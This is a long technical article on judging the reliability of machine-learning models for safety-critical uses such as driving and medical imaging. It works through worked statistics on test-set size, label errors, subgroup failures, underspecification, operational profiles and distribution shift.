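In the second scenario the monitor reaches the required 95% and then makes one error. How many more correct decisions would restore the lost confidence depends on what the log contains and on what the assessor ruled out in advance. After a first run of about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, the answers are:

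| What the log records | What the assessor ruled out | Further correct decisions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that an error occurred | An error rate of exactly zero, overall or for each type | about 10¹⁰ |
| The type of error | An overall error rate of zero | No number is enough |
| The type of error | A rate of zero for either type | about 10¹³ |

The middle row follows from the search for the worst case. The assessor has said that no monitor is perfect, but not that every monitor raises some false alarms. The assessor could therefore still believe that a good monitor never raises a false alarm and that all its rare errors are missed dangers. Under that belief, a single false alarm proves that the monitor is not good. Bayes' rule multiplies the 90% by zero, and no later success can raise the product. If the assessor can argue for a small minimum rate for each type of error (Salako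 and Muhammad use 10⁻¹⁵), a false alarm from a good monitor is very unlikely but possible, and confidence can recover.

If the log doesn't record error types, the assessor can't see the problem. Any monitor can make an error of some kind, so the calculation never multiplies by zero, and the assessor concludes that about 10¹⁰ more decisions will restore confidence. If the log did record the type, the same method would require a thousand times as many decisions or show that confidence can't be restored. The method's worst-case guarantee covers only the evidence that goes into it, so its result can be too optimistic when details are missing. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible split of the errors between the two types and keeping the lowest confidence.

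It is far-fetched to believe that a good monitor never raises false alarms, so the total loss of confidence is best read as a warning to justify both minimum rates before the test begins. The type of error also matters because Salako and Muhammad limit only the sum of the two error rates, which, like accuracy, does not separate missed dangers from false alarms. They say their targets are illustrative and not derived from hazard rates for the whole vehicle.

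### What weakens the count

All these formulas assume that the n test cases are independent, correctly labelled and new to the model, and that the same unchanged model is tested on all of them. Few real test sets meet all these conditions.

**Correlated cases.** At ten frames a second, 29,956 frames make 50 minutes of video, and frames from the same scene can be correlated. Suppose that 30,000 frames come from 300 scenes of 100 frames each, and that the model gets either every frame in a scene right or every frame wrong. The test then contains 300 independent cases, and a perfect score gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1% instead of 0.01%. For weaker correlation, survey statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 100 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 frames provide about as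 much evidence as 600 independent frames. It is safest to count scenes, journeys or patients instead of individual frames or images.

Salako and Muhammad show that merely doubting whether outcomes are independent can make an assessor lose confidence in a system after a long run of correct decisions. In their model, the assessor's confidence rises at first as correct decisions accumulate, then falls, because a very long run without errors begins to suggest that the system has been in an easy stretch, which is no guide to how it copes with a hard one.

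**Repeated use of one test set.** Suppose a team tries 20 models on the same 29,956 cases, and each model has a true error rate of 10⁻⁴. Each model then has a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 64%, and the team would naturally submit that one. To keep the risk at 5% for 20 models chosen in advance, the test would need about 59,900 cases. This kind of correction doesn't work if the team looks at the errors, adds similar images to the training data and tests again on the same set.

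Evidence from public benchmarks suggests that reusing a test set does less harm than this arithmetic implies. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by the original procedure, after the original set had been heavily reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images and not to reuse. This is reassuring for comparisons between models, but much less so for a claimed error rate of 10⁻⁴, where two or three images can decide whether the model passes.

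In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. In ImageNet's validation set, they estimated at least 6%, or 3,000 of its 50,000 labels, whereas a model with an error rate of 10⁻⁴ would make only five errors on that set.

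Some wrong labels make a model look worse than it is. Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, reviewed the remaining ImageNet mistakes of some leading models and judged that nearly half were not mistakes at all. Wrong labels that make a model look better than it is matter more for safety. If the annotators and the model both overlooked a pedestrian in the dark, the model's answer is scored as correct. Suppose annotators overlook one pedestrian in 1,000 and the model misses exactly those. Its measured miss rate is zero however large the test set, although its true miss rate is 10⁻³. A team that rechecks only the model's apparent errors will never find these cases, and its corrections can only improve the score. The team also has to recheck a random sample of the answers scored as correct, preferably with another sensor.

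Labels from real driving are also uncertain. When a monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation. Salako and Muhammad do not include the uncertainty in such labels in their calculation.

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Retraining can alter any of a network's answers, including those that were right before, and changing the detection threshold directly changes the miss rate. Littlewood and Strigini observed that in ordinary software there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that only a long run without failures can show that a fix was sound.

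Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the earlier evidence still counts after an update. Suppose the first version has driven the 69 million miles that an assessor with 90% prior confidence requires. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the first version needed, because the assessor's only prior belief about the new version is how it compares with the old one. A developer who updates the software every few weeks would have to drive those miles again after each release, or show by other means that the update did not make the system less safe.

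## Checking which errors the average hides

Even when a test set is large enough to measure the overall error rate precisely, that rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 100,000 images and counts 500 errors, for an accuracy of 99.5%. The images include 200 of cyclists at night, and the detector misses the cyclists in 100 of those.

| Images | Number | Errors | Error rate |
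| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclists at night | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All others | 99,800 | 400 | 0.4% |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |

Fixing all 100 misses would raise accuracy only to 99.6%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate, 0.54%, doesn't reveal the problem either. It is a sound limit for the average, but an assessor can't use it to judge how often the system misses cyclists.

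A developer who wants a higher accuracy score has little reason to fix the cyclist errors first, because correcting 150 confusions between buses and trucks would raise the score more. As the National Academies committee explains, statistical learning also tends to reach a low overall error rate by improving performance on common cases at the expense of rare ones.

### Giving errors different costs

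One remedy is to assign a weight to each type of error and add up the weights of all the errors. If a missed cyclist at night has a weight of 100 and any other error has a weight of 1, the errors above total 10,400, and fixing the 100 misses would remove 96% of that total.

The same method separates the three equally accurate pedestrian detectors from the first section. Here a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms:

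| Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 97.0% | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 97.0% | 1,020 |
| 30 | 0 | 97.0% | 3,000 |

Costs also determine where to set the decision threshold. If the probability that a pedestrian is present is q, reporting one has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm, and reporting nothing has an expected cost of q times the cost of a miss. Reporting is therefore cheaper when:

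q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, which also gives the highest accuracy. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/101, or about 1%.

This rule works only if the model's scores are real probabilities, so that about 1% of images with a score of 0.01 contain a pedestrian. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) warn in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that some can give arbitrarily high probabilities to inputs far from their training data. It is safer to count misses and false alarms at several thresholds on separate data and pick the threshold where those errors do the least total harm.

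Cost-weighted error depends on how many false alarms are treated as equal to one miss. The test data cannot determine this ratio, and one careful team might defend 20 while another defends 1,000. The measure is also an average, so at a ratio of 100, a developer could offset ten extra misses by removing 1,000 false alarms. It is useful for choosing a threshold or comparing models, but the safety target has to limit the miss rate separately.

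### Weighting objects by danger

When a car's detector misses an object, the danger depends on where the object is. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common metrics count this error the same as missing a person directly in front of the car, which makes the detector look worse than it is.

*Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) sorts objects by whether they pose an imminent risk of collision, a potential risk or neither, and reports recall for each class. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, instead give every object a weight between 0 and 1. The weight combines scores for the object's current distance, the closest distance at which it will pass if nothing changes course or speed, and the time until it does so. Each score has the form:

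score = max(0, 1 − x² / Z²)

Here x is the measured distance or time, and Z is a limit, chosen by the engineer, beyond which the score is zero. The three scores combine into the weight κ:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_passing)(1 − κ_time)

Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all objects present. (The numerator uses the detector's own estimates of position and speed, so errors in those also affect the result.)

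With limits of 20 metres for both distances and 8 seconds for the time, an oncoming car that is 10 metres away and will pass within 2 metres in one second scores 0.75, 0.99 and 0.98, for a weight of almost 1. A car 15 metres away that is driving off scores 0.44 for distance and zero for the other two scores. A detector that finds only the oncoming car has a safety-weighted recall of 70%, and one that finds only the departing car has 30%. Ordinary recall is 50% for both detectors.

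Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine car detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking differed from the average-precision ranking in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within half a metre of the car's true centre, and in 1,425 when it could lie up to four metres away. Many of these changes involved near-ties, however. In one four-metre case, the detector with the best average precision led by 0.889 to 0.886 but lost on the weighted measure by 0.926 to 0.929.

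The formula can also exaggerate an object's importance. An object on an exact collision course gets full weight even if the collision is a minute away, because a single score of 1 makes the whole weight 1. With a limit of 20 metres, a parked car that the vehicle will pass 3 metres away scores 0.98 for passing distance, almost the same as a car blocking the lane. An assessor should therefore ask how the developer chose the limits. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead treats an object as critical when it is closer than the safety distance calculated for the situation.

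A weighted metric is more convincing if it correlates with collision rates. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one that penalises a detector for placing an object too far away or failing to cover all of it as seen from the car. Across detectors in simulated driving, the metric's correlation with the collision rate was 0.925, against 0.699 for mean average precision.

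They also retrained a driving model to pay more attention to the near side of objects. On recorded drives, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while its standard detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer choosing by the standard score would have kept the version that collided more often. The other road users in a recording cannot react to the car, so the benefit on the road may differ.

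### Subgroups that nobody labelled

All of these weights are the same for a cyclist at night as for a cyclist at noon. Poor accuracy on cyclists at night is easy to find if someone has recorded the lighting and the type of road user for every image, but test sets often include only the label that the model has to predict.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied how coarse labels can hide errors. One model detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994 and a recall of 98.1% on 643 fractures. When a radiologist added finer labels to the test set, recall was only 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% on the 81 cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone.

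Finer labels reveal only the subgroups the radiologist thinks of. The most worrying result came from looking for a pattern in the errors of a model that detected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
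| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.87 | – |

A pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if it isn't. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, and its overall score of 0.87 mostly reflected its performance on patients who had already been treated.

Once the subgroups are known, a developer can report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of them. In the opening example it is at most 50%. Some training methods are designed to raise it. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, but it requires a group label for every training example. JTT ("just train twice") requires fewer group labels because it trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first model got wrong. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out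 that these methods typically do not specify how to find the groups that matter when the records needed to define them are missing.

Software can help find groups of images on which a model makes more errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to group images that the network represented similarly just before its final answer, then compared the clusters' error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where chest drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. It failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal implants appeared in 26% of the images in one cluster and 29% of those in the other, although the model's AUROC was 0.98 for implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

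More recent methods for finding weak subgroups still cluster a network's internal representations, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a limit of this approach. During training, a network learns to ignore variation unrelated to the label, such as differences in how an X-ray machine takes the image. Images from a badly adjusted machine may therefore not form a separate cluster, even if the model makes more errors on them. Hospital records don't help if nobody logged the settings, so the paper analyzes the frequency content of the images instead. A search that finds no weak subgroup is thus poor evidence that none exists.

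A developer can also find a real performance gap but misidentify its cause, because subgroups overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify small regions of mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of missing an abnormality even after the analysis accounted for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with misses, though density did affect false alarms. Adding more images of dense breasts to the training data might therefore have done little to reduce misses.

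### What subgroup testing costs

Every subgroup needs its own sample. Ruling out a 1% miss rate for cyclists at night requires a test on 299 of them with no misses. Such cyclists appear in one image in 500, so a random sample would need about 150,000 images to include that many.

Deliberately collecting images of cyclists at night is cheaper than relying on chance to supply them. The developer should keep these images in a separate test set, because adding them to the main one would change its mix of images and distort the overall error rate. Medical developers have to do this kind of testing anyway. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes performance on relevant subsets as an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US medical regulator.

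The number of subgroups grows quickly when conditions combine. Five kinds of weather, three light levels, four types of road user and five distance bands make 300 combinations. At 299 error-free cases each, testing them all would take 89,700 cases. If the model has to pass in every subgroup, testers don't need to correct for the number of tests, because a model with even one bad subgroup has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that subgroup.

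A good model with a true error rate of 0.1% in every subgroup would still make about 90 errors in those 89,700 cases, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one subgroup. The plan therefore has to use larger samples and allow some errors, or merge subgroups that engineers have good reason to expect will behave alike.

When a developer searches for weak subgroups, worst-group accuracy tends to make a model look worse than it is, because some subgroups score low by chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 95% in each of 20 subgroups, and the developer tests 100 cases from each. There is a 73% chance that at least one subgroup will score 91% or lower.

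The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits such chance findings. For each of m subgroups, the developer calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the subgroup were really no worse than the rest. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and accepts the gaps for that subgroup and all those before it as real. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the accepted findings will be false.

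That is a sensible rule for a research paper, but it discards some real weaknesses along with the false ones. In a safety review, overlooking a real weakness is usually worse than investigating a false one, so a suspicious subgroup is best treated as a possible weakness and checked on new images. For example, the model missed about 10% of the 38 subtle hip fractures, but with so few cases the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 22%.

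### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Even a complete table of subgroup results describes only one trained model. If the developer trains another model on the same data with the same code, it can have the same accuracy but different weaknesses.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the test set. They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate (one divided by the number of days a person stays infectious). A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Both fit the early data equally well, but 30% of the population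 is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

To test for this in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. They then tested all 50 on altered copies of the test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

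| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Strongly changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Strongly changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The spread on pixelated images is too large to be sampling noise, which would be at most about 0.2 points with 50,000 images. Accuracy on the standard images was also a poor predictor of which models would be most accurate on the altered ones.

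The medical experiments were smaller. One used ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetic patients. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. For a model that predicts kidney injury, the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two copies of this model changed many of their decisions, but the changes mostly affected different patients or times in each copy.

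The evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Accuracy on one of four skin types varied between copies more than chance would easily explain, with a p-value of 0.03. But four independent tests have an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low by chance alone. D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

Underspecification, where equally accurate copies of a model behave differently, has a different remedy from the chest-drain problem. Drains were correlated with the label in that data, so relying on them helped any model trained to predict the label, and the developer has to change the data or the task. With underspecification, the developer can test several copies and keep the one that performs best, without losing accuracy. That copy then needs testing on new images, because its result may have been due to chance.

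Later work has narrowed the claim. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, but nearly all of that was noise from the limited number of test images. The true accuracy on images from the same source varied by only about 0.03 points, and seeds that did well on half of the test set did hardly better than average on the other half. ImageNet models behaved similarly on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.26 points on sketches of the same objects. The choice of seed, which matters little on inputs that resemble the training data, therefore matters more on inputs that differ from it.

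In medical imaging, where data sets are small, the random seed used in training can affect which method appears better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between two methods whose scores vary by one point from seed to seed. A claim that one method was better became trustworthy only when it led by more than three points. They took the one-point figure from studies with at most a few hundred test cases, and they expect less variation on larger sets. The three-point margin applies to claims about a training method, while an assessor with a single fixed model can test that model directly.

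Changing the random seed used in training can affect subgroups much more than the average. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recogniser with six seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in the training data, but by 8.57 points on a public collection of more varied voices. The seed with the best result on the familiar recordings had the worst result on the public collection. In a separate test by ethnicity, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across seeds, while the usual 95% interval for a single model was 1.76 points wide.

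Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced these differences but did not remove them. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to repeat the subgroup tests, even if the overall score has not changed.

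## Checking that the test data match actual use

A model's error rate in service depends on its error rate for each subgroup and on how often each subgroup occurs. Engineers call these frequencies the operational profile, and a model has no single error rate without one.

### One model, several error rates

Suppose a detector is used only by day, when it gets 0.1% of images wrong, and on rainy nights, when it gets 5% wrong. Its overall error rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each condition occurs.

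| Share of night rain | Calculation | Overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% | 0.149% |
| 10% | 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% | 0.59% |

The same model makes four times as many errors in the wetter place. If the limit on the error rate were 0.2%, the model would meet it only where night rain makes up at most about 2% of inputs. A larger test set that still had 1% night rain would not reveal the problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.149% error rate.

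An assessor who knows the error rate for each condition can recalculate the overall error rate for any mix of conditions without testing new images. This requires enough test cases for each rare condition. If 1% of a 30,000-image test set shows night rain, that condition has only 300 images. With 15 errors among them, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 7.6%. If night rain makes up 10% of inputs in actual use, replacing the observed rate with the upper bound raises the estimated overall error rate from 0.59% to about 0.85%.

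If the developer can defend only a range for the share of night rain, the claim has to use the least favourable end of that range. Without a defensible range, the only safe claim is the 5% for the worst condition, which no mix of the two conditions can exceed.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) traces this idea to ordinary software, where two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because one of them more often enters the inputs that trigger a fault. Adams's study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of errors a team has found and fixed is therefore a poor guide to reliability.

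Tests used to estimate reliability have to reflect how often each kind of case occurs in actual use, but hard cases are overrepresented in tests meant to find faults. One test set can serve both purposes if the team records how heavily it oversampled each kind of hard case and reduces the weight of those results to match.

Many data sets do not follow any profile, because their makers balanced the categories so that the model would learn all of them. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* points out that recording a profile is easier than building a test set because the recordings need no labels. A profile can go out of date as actual use changes. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) calls such changes a major challenge for every safety argument that relies on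 field testing. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs during use can give some warning.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Two weather conditions only crudely describe what a camera sees. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the inputs much more finely. They illustrate their method with a toy problem from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square and the model predicts its colour.

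1. **Divide the inputs into cells.** Each cell has to be so small that all inputs in it share one correct label. From the distances between points of different colours, they estimated a limit of 0.004013 for the toy data. They chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells.
2. **Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell.** Kernel density estimation replaces every recorded point with a small smooth hill and adds the hills up. The height at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its share of the operational profile.
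3. **Estimate the error rate in each cell.** A cell takes its correct label from the recorded points inside it. If it has none, the model's own majority answer counts as correct. If it contains points of both colours, the method sets its error rate to 100%. In all other cells, the software draws random points and counts the wrong answers.
4. **Add up the cells.** The overall error rate is the sum of each cell's share multiplied by its error rate.
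5. **Report the uncertainty.** Each estimate has a variance, and the method combines them on the assumption that they are independent. The 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the combined variance.

They applied the method to three toy data sets and, with shortcuts, to two public image collections: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs. Four of the five results are:

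| Data | Ordinary test error | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by the profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens toy problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Toy problem with sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens problem, the weighted error is higher than the plain average because the model makes most of its errors near the border between the colours, where inputs are also most common.

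The gap between the test error and the weighted error is hard to reconcile with the method's assumption that the recorded data follow the operational profile. If the test points follow it too, the ordinary test error already estimates the same quantity, and the two should agree apart from sampling error. They differ by a factor of nearly ten on the sparse toy data, and in the opposite direction on the images. Zhao, Huang and colleagues attribute this to how well the models tolerate small changes, with more tolerant models giving lower results.

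The rule for empty cells probably contributes too. When the model is consistently wrong in a cell with no recorded points, the method counts every answer there as right. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption if the model does worse than guessing in some regions. For images, the method fills each small region with uniform random noise, which may poorly represent the variation a real camera produces.

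The published upper bounds also need checking. For the Siemens problem, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004, whose square root is 0.002, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88%. The table lists 0.49%, which is the result without the square root. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the bound is too low by nearly half.

### Why images are harder

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and even splitting each pixel's range in two would make about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divided this smaller space into cells, and examined only the most common ones. For CIFAR-10 that meant 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each, or about 43 hours if run one after another. They reported no uncertainty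 for either dataset.

Skipping the rare cells seriously weakens safety evidence. The paper suggests examining enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the profile and assuming the model is always wrong in the rest. This is cautious, but it adds one percentage point to the estimated error rate, which rules out any claim of an error rate below 10⁻².

The extended version of *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* instead picks images at random, tests the model on small variations of each, and weights each image by how common its kind is. This yields a variance, but the calculation ignores uncertainty in the profile and in each image's error rate.

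The weighting looks wrong. If the images already occur in their operational proportions, as the method assumes, a random sample already contains more of the common kinds, and weighting them again counts the operational profile twice. Suppose the inputs fall into two equally large regions, one with 90% of use and the other with 10%. The rarer region would receive a weight of 0.1² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1%, instead of 10%. An assessor should also ask for the unweighted average.

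The extended version applies the method to a simulated underwater robot, compressing its images from 196,608 values to 8, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. The remaining problems it lists include estimating a profile accurately from sparse data and labelling new inputs correctly. It also expresses doubt that any other method can be as rigorous with weaker assumptions.

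### Estimating performance by situation

Larger divisions are easier to fill with data and easier for an engineer to understand, although each one mixes easy and hard inputs. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating domain into situations such as fog at dawn or dusk and keep a separate estimate for each. They tested an object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. For people, the results included:

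| Situation | Detected | Missed | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The results for the 22 people in fog are enough to show a real weakness. If detections were independent, a detector with a recall of 65.3% would find five or fewer of them in less than one test in 10,000. The sample is still too small to show how large the weakness is. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 91%, and several of the people may appear in the same image, so their detections may not be independent.

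CUBICS starts each situation with a weak prior equal to one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss. For people in fog, the estimated recall becomes (5 + 1) / (22 + 2), or 25%. CUBICS calculates uncertainty as 2 / (n + 2), where n is the number of real observations, which gives 0.00008 for the pooled result. When Herd and colleagues instead combined the situations, allowing for sparse data in some and doubt about how often each occurs, the uncertainty rose to 0.0017, about 21 times as much. The formula would give the same uncertainty for a pooled sample of about 1,150 people, although the data included 24,650.

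The combined recall was still 65.3% because the frequencies came from the same test images. To estimate recall for a bus service in a foggy port, a developer would have to use frequencies recorded there instead.

The prior matters most where data are scarcest. The test set included only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates the recall at 33%, because one of its three observations is an imaginary detection from the prior. Herd and colleagues prefer this to a recall of exactly zero based on a single truck. But this average is too high for a safety claim, so an assessor should use the upper bound on the miss rate, which is 100% after one miss in one case.

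CUBICS can also account for uncertainty about the car's situation. If the probability of rain is 80%, it adds 0.8 of a miss to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. When the researchers deliberately assigned clear-day results to fog, only a few were enough to visibly raise the detector's estimated performance in fog, because there was so little real fog data. A developer who cannot identify fog reliably will therefore tend to overrate the detector in fog. CUBICS also never discounts old results, so its estimates lag behind if performance drifts.

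### The task mix for language models

For a language model, the profile is the mix of tasks that people give it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested four models that were then widely available, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test for high-school students. Sonnet scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Weighting these scores by three task mixes gives:

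| Share of RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o does better only if RACE-H tasks make up less than about 3% of use. The mix of tasks matters even more to someone who needs several correct answers in a row. If tasks are independent, GPT-4o has a 26% chance of getting ten in a row right with the first mix and a 0.5% chance with the last.

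The paper's full method accounts for uncertainty from the test sample and from a range of prior beliefs, and reports a band instead of a single figure. But its profiles are simulated. The 51.7%, for example, reflects the relative sizes of the two benchmarks, not how people use the models. GPT-4o's 55.2% on RACE-H also needs checking, because it is the lowest score in the paper's table, while another passage ranks GPT-4o second of the four on that benchmark. The dependence on the task mix follows from the arithmetic, whichever score is right.

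### Moving to new data

All these methods reweight conditions that the test set already contains. A new hospital or camera may change the images, and then the error rate within each condition can change too. Accuracy can drop even when a new test set is carefully built to match the original, as Recht and colleagues found when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that the performance of pneumonia detectors varied between hospitals.

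Later work on tumours found a much larger spread. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models to recognise tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from those hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on slides from a new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

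A test on supposedly new data is also misleading if the model has already seen similar data. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), researchers gave an image model extra training on blood-cell images from one scanner. Its score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.321 on images from that scanner, but by only 0.101 and 0.061 on images from two other scanners. A developer who presents results from a "new" scanner should therefore show that no images from that scanner were in the training data, including the data for any pretrained model.

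### The best defence of test accuracy

Large drops do not make test accuracy useless. If every model loses accuracy in a regular way, the test score still predicts which will do best on the new data, and perhaps how well. Miller and colleagues checked this with more than 3,000 trained models and found a strikingly regular pattern on most of the data they tried:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b

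Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The constants a and b are the same for all models but differ between pairs of data sets. R² measures how closely the models follow the line and equals 1 for a perfect fit.

| Original and new data | Models | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 and a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and Recht's rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
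| Satellite images from 2002–2013 and 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from old and new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Simple methods such as nearest-neighbour matching fell on the same line as deep networks. This is good evidence that a higher score on a familiar test set usually reflects a real improvement. A developer choosing between ten candidate models for a new city has good reason to start with the most accurate one.

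The tumour slides are the clearest exception to the pattern. Neither averaging each type of model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strongly altering the training images reduced it a good deal. The pattern also did not hold for some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images.

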